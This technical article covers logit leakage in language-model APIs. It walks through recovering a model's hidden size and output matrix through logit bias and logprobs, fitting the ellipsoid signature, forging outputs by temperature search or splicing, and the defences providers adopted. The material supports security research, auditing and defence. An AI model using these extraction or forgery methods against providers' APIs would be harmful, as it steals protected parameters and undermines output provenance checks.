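To check an output, a verifier uses W to recover the hidden state, undoes the learned addition and multiplication, and measures the length of the result. Finlayson and colleagues scale this length so that it should be 1. The verifier needs W and the normalisation's learned numbers, but not the prompt or any other layer.

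| Output | Log-ratios | Recovered h | Scaled length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Genuine | (2.8, 1.6) | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 |
| Genuine | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Forged | (3.2, 2.8) | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.41 |

The last row is the earlier forgery with centred values (0.6, 0.2, 1.8, −2.6). It passed the subspace test because it satisfies the linear equation, but it has the wrong length.

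Genuine outputs have lengths slightly below 1 because the software adds a small constant ε, such as 0.00001, to the average squared entry before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. If the average squared entry is m, the scaled length is √(m/(m + ε)), which is 0.999995 for m = 1 and 0.995 for m = 0.001. The outputs therefore lie just inside the ellipsoid, and the verifier has to allow a small margin. Finlayson and colleagues measured the lengths in a model with a hidden size of 64 and in a Llama 3 model with a hidden size of 4,096. Both sets were close to 1, and the larger model's were closer.

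API settings can also affect the check. If the normalisation adds no constants, a temperature of 2 halves every length, which a verifier can still recognise. If the API returns fewer than d tokens, the verifier sees only a projection of the ellipsoid. An output outside this projection can't have come from the model, but many models could have produced an output inside it.

Finlayson and colleagues tested the check on OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss 20B. They gave each model's outputs the linear signatures of the others, then measured how far the lengths were from 1. The target model's own outputs were always closest to 1, by several orders of magnitude. The check even distinguished OLMo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint. This is good evidence that different models' outputs don't fall on each other's ellipsoids by chance. But the researchers didn't adjust the converted outputs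 to fit the target's ellipsoid, so the test doesn't measure how hard deliberate forgery is.

### Fitting the ellipsoid and narrowing G

A customer who doesn't know W can try to find the ellipsoid from the model's outputs, as Carlini and colleagues had described in 2024. In the toy model, the ellipse has an equation of the form a·u_1² + b·u_1·u_2 + c·u_2² = 1. The three genuine outputs in the table give

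4a + 4b + 4c = 1

7.84a + 4.48b + 2.56c = 1

4a = 1

The solution is a = 0.25, b = −0.5 and c = 0.5, which gives the ellipse's equation divided by 2. An ellipsoid in d dimensions with an unknown centre has d(d + 3)/2 coefficients, so the customer needs about d²/2 outputs to find it, compared with only about d to find the subspace.

The ellipsoid also reveals more about W. The subspace alone gives W·G, where G could be any invertible matrix. Someone who also knows the ellipsoid can choose coordinates that turn it back into a sphere. For the toy model, one such choice is (u_1 − u_2)/2 and u_2/2.

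| True hidden state, scaled to length 1 | Recovered state |
|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| (0.99, 0.14) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.71, −0.71) | (1, 0) |

Each recovered state is the true one rotated by 45 degrees, so the angles between the states are correct. No one can determine the rotation from the outputs, because a rotated circle is the same circle. Similarly, the customer recovers W up to a rotation or reflection, with the normalisation's multipliers multiplied in and, if they started from logprobs, the average row subtracted from each row. Angles between tokens' rows in this matrix are meaningful, but W·G distorts them.

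Finlayson and colleagues tried this on a model with 1 million parameters and a hidden size of 64. They used a fitting method that allows only ellipsoids, because Carlini and colleagues' method sometimes failed on small models. That method fits any quadratic surface, and the deviations caused by ε can make the best fit something other than an ellipsoid. The recovered centre, rotation and stretching were close to the true values, though ε made the estimated stretching slightly too small.

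The minimum for this model is 2,079 outputs, but accuracy was still improving slowly at around 40,000. An attack on a commercial model might therefore need many more than the minimum, although ε matters less in larger models.

### What copying costs

The cost of collecting the outputs grows slightly faster than d³. The forger needs about d²/2 outputs and has to measure about d logprobs for each, since the subspace determines the rest. If an API returns a fixed number of logprobs per call, the number of calls is therefore proportional to d³. Calls also get more expensive as d grows, because the forger runs out of single-token prompts and has to pay for longer ones.

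Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at OpenAI's prices from September 2025:

| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 | 10,813,574 | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 |

The last cost is hypothetical and is based on gpt-4-turbo's price. The hidden size for gpt-3.5-turbo is an upper estimate. If the true size is 4,096, we estimate the cost falls to about $100,000. All three figures assume that the forger can use a logit bias to measure any token's logprob.

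The forger then has to solve about d²/2 equations with as many unknowns. Standard methods for solving n equations take time proportional to n³, or d⁶ here, so doubling the hidden size d makes the fit take 64 times as long. Finlayson and colleagues timed their program on 64 processors for dimensions from 8 to 256. By extrapolating, they estimated that the fit would take 4 years for babbage-002, 254 years for a hidden size of 4,096 and 16,167 years for Llama 3 70B. They warn that these figures are only meant to give an intuition.

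Fitting times depend heavily on the program and the machine. For a hidden size of 4,096, there are 8.4 million equations, and ordinary elimination would take about 4 × 10^20 operations. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second could do that in about seven minutes, if it could hold the roughly 560 terabytes of coefficients. With noisy outputs, the forger would need more of them and perhaps a slower method that guarantees an ellipsoid. Still, we think a forger with such a machine might find it harder to collect the outputs than to fit them. For anyone without one, memory is a serious obstacle. It prevented Finlayson and colleagues from speeding up large fits with GPUs, and the approximations they tried ruined the accuracy.

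Progress on a related mathematical problem has not made forgery easier. *Sharp Phase Transition for Ellipsoid Fitting* (de la Cerda, Potechin and colleagues, 2026) considers random points that were not drawn from an ellipsoid. It proves that an ellipsoid centred on the origin almost always passes through all of them if there are fewer than about d²/4, and almost never if there are more. For d = 4,096, the threshold is about 4.2 million points. A forger with fewer outputs than this could therefore find an ellipsoid that fits them perfectly but is still wrong.

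Passing the threshold doesn't make the fitted ellipsoid unique. Each output gives one linear equation, and even an ellipsoid with a known centre has d(d + 1)/2 unknown coefficients. *The Spectral Distribution of Matrix Least Squares Solutions* (2026) confirms that the equations from random points are almost surely independent up to that number. With fewer outputs, other ellipsoids close to the true one fit equally well.

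### The ellipsoid as a secret key

Finlayson and colleagues suggest using the ellipsoid as a secret key, because it is easy to check an output against the ellipsoid but hard to find the ellipsoid itself. They compare their scheme to a message authentication code, in which the sender and receiver share a key. The sender uses the key to compute a short tag from each message, and the receiver recomputes the tag to check it. Here, the logprobs are the message, and their position on the ellipsoid serves as the tag.

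Suppose the law required providers to give their ellipsoids to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful output and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the logprobs against the provider's ellipsoid without seeing the rest of the model or its hidden prompt. The user presumably couldn't have forged the logprobs, so a match would support the user's claim.

An ordinary authentication code would be more secure, but the provider would have to add it to the API, whereas the ellipsoid is already present in every full output. Finlayson and colleagues also discuss *zkLLM*, an alternative that gives a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an output, but running the model this way takes much more computation.

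Both holders can produce valid outputs, as with any shared key. The third party could therefore fabricate evidence against the provider, so the scheme depends on trusting the third party. The third party also has to be sure that the provider handed over the right ellipsoid, and it needs a new one whenever the provider changes the last layer.

### Weaknesses of the scheme

The difficulty of copying the ellipsoid grows only polynomially with the hidden size. Doubling the hidden size multiplies the number of calls by about 8 and the fitting time by 64. With a good cryptographic key, each additional bit doubles the work of guessing it, so a slightly longer key can make an attack infeasible.

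A forger may not need the whole ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues know of no way to forge an output without fitting the ellipsoid, but they can't rule one out, so they call the signature forgery-resistant rather than unforgeable. In their June 2026 paper on token rankings, they acknowledge that their earlier work showed only that copying the parameters is hard. It is still an open question whether forging a single output is easier.

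If the verifier answers unlimited requests and the model's normalisation adds no constants, a forger can find an output that passes by trial and error. The forger starts with any output in the right subspace and varies the temperature, which changes the output's length without changing the order of the tokens. Some temperature gives the right length, and for the forged toy output it is 1.41. If the verifier accepts lengths within 0.1% of 1, and the forger knows that the output's length is between 0.5 and 2, about 700 attempts are enough. A verifier could prevent this by limiting the number of requests and giving a single verdict on a whole reply, so that the forger couldn't test each token separately.

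Genuine outputs can be misleading too. A forger could save many of the model's outputs and splice them together so that their top tokens spell out any chosen text, and every step would pass the check. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the verifier could either keep a database of everything the model has produced, which would be expensive, or use prompt inversion to test whether each output fits the text before it. Inverters often get the wording wrong, so prompt inversion would provide evidence of splicing but not proof. The ellipsoid check also gives no information about the user's prompt, so a user could ask the model to repeat something harmful.

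Like a linear signature, the ellipsoid changes if fine-tuning alters the last layer, so a mismatch doesn't prove that an output came from an unrelated model. Fine-tuning only the earlier layers leaves the ellipsoid unchanged.

The most immediate obstacle is access to logprobs. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote the paper, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider they knew of that offered them, and only for a few models. Being able to set a logit bias can partly make up for missing logprobs. Chen and Gong used only the returned tokens to recover the whole output matrix, up to an invertible matrix G, of a small model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden size of 64. But measuring the gaps between logits took most of the queries, and they have not yet tried the method with a large vocabulary.

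*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an audit that, unlike the ellipsoid check, needs the provider's cooperation from the start but doesn't rely on a secret shape. The provider publishes a cryptographic hash of its model and sends a commitment to the logits with each reply, so it can't change them later. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then reveals who they are and demands proof for a reply they received. The provider has to store about 1 kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models.

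### Token rankings as a harder signature

In June 2026, Finlayson and colleagues proposed a signature that needs no probabilities. It is the set of token rankings a model can produce, which differs for every model. Given a ranking and a candidate W, a verifier can use linear programming to check whether any hidden state would produce that ranking.

They proved that finding a matrix that allows a given set of rankings is at least as hard as any problem in NP, a class that includes many problems with no known efficient solution. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and nobody knows how hard typical ones are. In a small experiment, they tried to fit a 128-by-64 matrix to rankings from a hidden matrix. With 48 rankings, three of five attempts succeeded, but none of the three fitted matrices allowed any of 2,000 new rankings from the hidden matrix. With more than 50 rankings, fitting generally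 failed.

This signature is even easier to lose than the ellipsoid. After one training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, Pythia 70M could no longer produce any of 100 full rankings it had produced before the step.

A provider that publishes full rankings also reveals W approximately, though not accurately enough to forge the signature. Publishing only part of each ranking avoids this. For Pythia 70M, publishing between the top 370 and the top 16,000 tokens would identify the model without revealing W. A user can build such a list by repeatedly banning the top token, but OpenAI's old limit of 300 biased tokens would have stopped them at 301 tokens, slightly below this range.

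## Whether logit leakage is a vulnerability or an accountability feature

The two groups that found the leak in early 2024 agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about how providers should respond. Carlini and colleagues called it an attack, warned the affected companies and proposed defences. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call it a feature, because customers could use it to check what a provider was selling them.

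### The case for closing the leak

A company that hides its model's size presumably thinks the secret is valuable, and Carlini and colleagues measured the exact hidden dimension of one GPT-3.5 model for $200. By ordinary security standards this leak is a flaw, even if nobody has yet found a way to profit from it. Logit bias and logprobs each look harmless, but together they exposed part of the model's weights.

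Rivals can also use the hidden size to roughly estimate the total number of parameters. Carlini and colleagues suggested that knowing the output layer might help with other attacks, and that changes in it could reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works. They were surprised that an outsider could recover any weights from a production model, and worried that someone would extend the method to recover more.

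They left open how dangerous such attacks are, and whether the attacks threaten providers more than distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's outputs. The case for restricting APIs depends heavily on the second question, because if text alone is enough to train a good copy, hiding the logits protects little of commercial value. Attempts to recover deeper layers have so far needed access that commercial APIs don't offer.

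### The case for leaving it open

Finlayson and colleagues conclude that providers don't need to change their APIs. They argue that a rival who learns the hidden size can't use it to reconstruct the model's weights or improve their own model. Full outputs do help with distillation and prompt inversion, but both threats already existed. The leakage also lets customers detect model updates and catch companies that misuse open models. Providers benefit too, because they can prove that a model is theirs and customers are more likely to trust a company they can check.

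Events since then have strengthened the general case for outside checks. Chauvin and colleagues point to three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. Regulators have a similar problem if they assess a model once and then assume the API keeps serving it.

But the accountability argument holds only if customers need the low-rank leak, and not just a few logprobs. The Grok incidents aren't evidence of this, since a new system prompt leaves the output subspace unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues found suspected changes using a few ordinary logprobs per query, and a later method does similar monitoring from text alone. The subspace does allow some things these methods don't, such as matching a single output to a model without knowing the prompt. However,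 we know of no published case in which anyone used it to catch a commercial provider.

### Distillation and stolen prompts

The leak only makes known threats more efficient, but the savings can be large. Suppose a rival wants the full probability distribution at a million positions in a training text. We estimate that the reference-token method would cost $125,000 at GPT-3.5 Turbo's early 2024 prices. Finding the output subspace first would cost $512 and reduce the cost of collecting the distributions to about $5,000.

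By the same estimate, a million tokens of ordinary text costs about $5, even with a separate call for each token, and text may be more useful for training a copy. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, training on a fine-tuned model's written solutions recovered far more of the improvement from fine-tuning than training on its full logits did. One experiment on a small model isn't conclusive, but it suggests that hiding logits does little to prevent copying.

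Prompt theft is a better reason for concern. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues thought that more efficient inversion, or recovering prompts from model outputs, was unlikely to do much harm. A year later, Finlayson co-wrote the PILS paper, whose method used the low-rank structure of logits to recover far more prompts word for word than the earlier single-step method. PILS usually got the wording of real system messages wrong, though. Closing the leak would reduce the risk of prompt theft but not remove it, because other inversion methods need only the model's text output.

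People also disagree about whether a system prompt deserves protection. A provider may regard its prompt as a trade secret, but a customer investigating something like the Grok incidents would have good reason to read it.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini and colleagues told every provider they knew to be vulnerable about the attack, and several others in case a variant worked on them. They didn't publish until the affected providers had defences in place. They argued that keeping the flaw secret wouldn't have kept anyone safe, because Finlayson and colleagues had found it independently and malicious groups could too.

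OpenAI had already restricted its API once, in 2023. Until then, users could get logprobs for every token of a prompt by combining logprobs with "echo", a setting that returns the prompt along with the reply. OpenAI stopped allowing the combination but kept each setting on its own. Carlini and colleagues cite this as a precedent for their proposal to forbid using logprobs and a logit bias in the same query.

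After the disclosure, OpenAI adopted a milder version of that proposal. In March 2024 it stopped applying the user's bias to the returned logprobs, so developers could still use logit bias and logprobs together. This made the attack more expensive but didn't prevent it. We estimate that measuring a hidden size of 4,096 from 5,000 prompts and 5,000 tokens would have cost about $31 before the change, and about $460 by searching with biases and reading only the returned tokens.

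Recovering the output matrix W takes far more queries. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that a token-only search would cost $16,384 for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they seem to have used a base-10 logarithm where binary search needs base 2. Using base 2 raises the estimate to about $54,000. Carlini and colleagues' balanced search would lower the cost to about $7,600, with somewhat less precision. Finlayson and colleagues note that one group could publish the subspace for everyone else to use, which makes high prices weak protection.

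Google also changed its API after the disclosure, but Carlini and colleagues don't describe the change. One developer later reported in *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that they hit a daily limit on requests with logprobs after three calls. In July 2025, Google announced logprobs for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to see the model's other candidate tokens.

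Google's newer models then stopped returning logprobs. Developers reported the change for Gemini 3 and 3.1 in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, and one said Gemini 2.5 had stopped as well. Another developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug. The reply was that the API was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. It gave no reason, so the decision may have had nothing to do with the leak.

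### What the APIs return in late 2026

OpenAI's general API reference still describes both logit bias and logprobs, but the newest models support less. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove all logprob settings unless they turn reasoning off, and reasoning can't be turned off in two of the models.

| Models | Logprobs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | none | OpenAI's guide, November 2026 |
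| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning off | OpenAI's guide, November 2026 |
| Gemini 3.X | none | forum reply to J_Kvt, 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | J_Kvt's own tests, 2026 |
| xAI's models | 8 per token | Chauvin and colleagues' tests, 2025 |
| Anthropic's models | none reported | Chauvin and colleagues' tests, 2025 |

The last two rows are the least certain because the evidence is a year old and Chauvin and colleagues gave examples of the models that returned logprobs rather than a full list. Their examples included every xAI model available through OpenRouter but none of Anthropic's models.

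OpenAI's rule for GPT-6 continues an older pattern. A developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wrote that none of OpenAI's reasoning models had offered logprobs since o1-preview in 2024. Some later GPT-5 models did offer them, and one developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* eventually got 20 logprobs per token from GPT-5.4.

Reasoning would make the leak harder to exploit even if the API returned logprobs. The model writes hidden text that can differ each time before its visible answer. Repeated queries then measure different hidden states, so the user can't combine the results into one full list of logits. OpenAI also doesn't let users set the temperature while reasoning is on, so they can't request the greedy decoding that bias searches rely on.

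Published accounts conflict on which providers offer logprobs. In October 2025, Finlayson and his co-authors named OpenAI as the only major provider they knew of that offered them. By then, Google had announced logprobs for Gemini, and Chauvin and colleagues were recording them from xAI's Grok 4.

Logprobs are more common among companies that serve open models. In December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues reported a test of all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter. Of the 710 that replied normally, 164 (23%) returned logprobs on request. Fireworks AI and Azure gave 5 per token, xAI gave 8 and the others gave 20. The other 103 endpoints failed, many because of rate limits, so the share of all endpoints that return logprobs could be anywhere from 20% to 33%. Popular models have many endpoints, so the test doesn't show what share of models or of customers' requests has logprobs.

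### What each defence stops and costs

Carlini and colleagues discuss eight defences, and Finlayson and colleagues assess some of the same ones.

| Defence | What it stops | Cost to users or provider |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | precise recovery of full lists from a few logprobs | users can't steer or constrain output |
| Replace it with a block-list | raising unlikely tokens into view | users can ban tokens but not favour them |
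| Allow bias or logprobs, not both | the cheapest methods | users can't see how a bias changed the probabilities |
| Add noise to the logits | precise recovery of W | less accurate probabilities for everyone |
| Limit biased queries per prompt | collecting enough logits for one prompt | the provider has to track everyone's queries |
| Detect suspicious queries | attackers who don't disguise themselves | honest users may trigger alarms |
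| Falsely widen the last layer | measuring the true hidden size | slightly more computation |
| Change the architecture | the low-rank structure itself | a new model, often a slower one |

Both groups think removing logit bias would work but are reluctant to recommend it. Developers rely on the setting, and researchers have used it to imitate the effects of fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues also warned that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might leak the same information. Ellis and colleagues later partly confirmed this with NightVision, which samples at a high temperature without logit bias, though its estimates were rough.

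A block-list stops the original attack, but a user could still work down the vocabulary by repeatedly banning the top tokens, so the provider would have to limit the length of the list. A limit of 300 tokens would protect a hidden size of 4,096, because the user has to see more than 4,096 tokens per prompt to measure it.

Noise has to stay the same when a user repeats a prompt, or the user could remove it by averaging. Carlini and colleagues simulated this kind of noise on GPT-2, ada and babbage to measure the trade-off between protecting W and keeping the outputs useful. We think noise is a poor way to hide the hidden size. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each logit would typically change the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by about 15%. But a user with 5,000 full lists could still detect any direction that changes a typical logit by more than about 0.002.

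Compressing a model's weights doesn't conceal its hidden size either. Carlini and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights and found the same hidden size with the same number of queries. Compression changes the entries of W, but the logits are still combinations of its d columns.

A limit on biased queries would keep the user from learning d or more logits per prompt. To protect hidden sizes up to 4,096 from someone who learns five logits per query, the provider could allow 819 biased queries per prompt. It would have to choose this limit without regard to the model's real hidden size, or the limit would reveal that size. An attacker could also open many accounts, so the provider would have to count all customers' queries together, which creates a privacy risk.

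Detecting an attack looks easier, because few ordinary customers send one short prompt thousands of times with different biases, though attackers have often evaded similar detectors for other attacks on machine learning systems. An honest auditor collecting full lists would also send the same queries as a thief.

In false widening, the provider adds extra columns to W, at right angles to the existing ones, and extra random entries to the hidden state. In the four-token toy model, the provider could add the column (0.01, 0.02, −0.02, −0.01). If the random entry is 1, the logits 2, 1, 3 and −2 become 2.01, 1.02, 2.98 and −2.01. The probabilities barely change, but the left side of the model's equation is now 0.1 instead of 0, so a user would count three dimensions instead of two. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden size of 768, look like a model with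 a hidden size of 1,024.

This defence might satisfy both providers and customers. The widened subspace is still the same for every prompt, so customers could probably use it as a signature and notice when it changes. The provider would have to derive the random entries from the prompt, because a user could average away entries that changed with every call. Nobody appears to have tested whether the defence works as a compromise.

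A new architecture could remove the low-rank structure completely. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing W with two layers separated by a nonlinear function, with a hidden layer wider than the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second layer alone would need more than 10 billion weights, more than all of OLMo 2 7B. Finlayson and colleagues prefer existing designs that avoid the bottleneck, such as byte-level models, which also fix some problems caused by large vocabularies. Either change would remove the linear signature along with the leak.

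### Access for auditors

Providers could also give full logprobs only to accredited auditors, though we know of none that has tried this. Neither 2024 paper proposes it. Finlayson and colleagues want every customer to be able to check, and Carlini and colleagues consider only restrictions that apply to all users.

OpenAI already vets organisations before giving them access to GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and to Daybreak, a programme for cybersecurity defenders. It doesn't list logprobs among the benefits of either, but it could use a similar process to approve auditors.

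The main weakness is that the provider would know which queries came from an auditor, so it could serve the approved model to auditors and a cheaper one to everyone else. Chauvin and colleagues raise a similar worry about providers recognising monitoring queries, though they think the damage to a provider's reputation if it were caught would deter this. An auditor could reduce the risk by also buying ordinary access under another name and comparing the text from the two accounts. The IMMACULATE scheme goes further by having the auditor pose as a customer.

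Other compromises would reveal less to the auditor. A provider could give a trusted third party its ellipsoid as a secret key, or publish part of each token ranking, which can identify a model without revealing W. It could also monitor itself by using logprob tracking in its own tests, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest. OpenAI's API reference describes a "system fingerprint" that developers can use to detect changes in the software and hardware behind a model. However, the provider issues the fingerprint, so customers can rely on it only if the provider is honest.

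The compromise with the best record is OpenAI's 2024 policy of returning up to 20 logprobs unaffected by the user's logit bias. It let Chauvin and colleagues monitor GPT-4.1 for almost nothing, yet 20 logprobs are far too few to reveal the hidden size directly. Combined with a limit on bias searches, this policy would give customers most of the practical benefit and protect most of what Carlini and colleagues wanted to protect. OpenAI and Google have moved away from this approach with their newest models, and neither explained why in the documentation and forum replies announcing the change.

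The security argument is much weaker for companies that serve open models. Anyone can download the weights, so the hidden size and W aren't secret, and the provider has only its system prompt and any fine-tuning of its own to protect. Nearly all the changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected were in open models, and the researchers hope customers will start to demand logprobs from the companies that serve these models.
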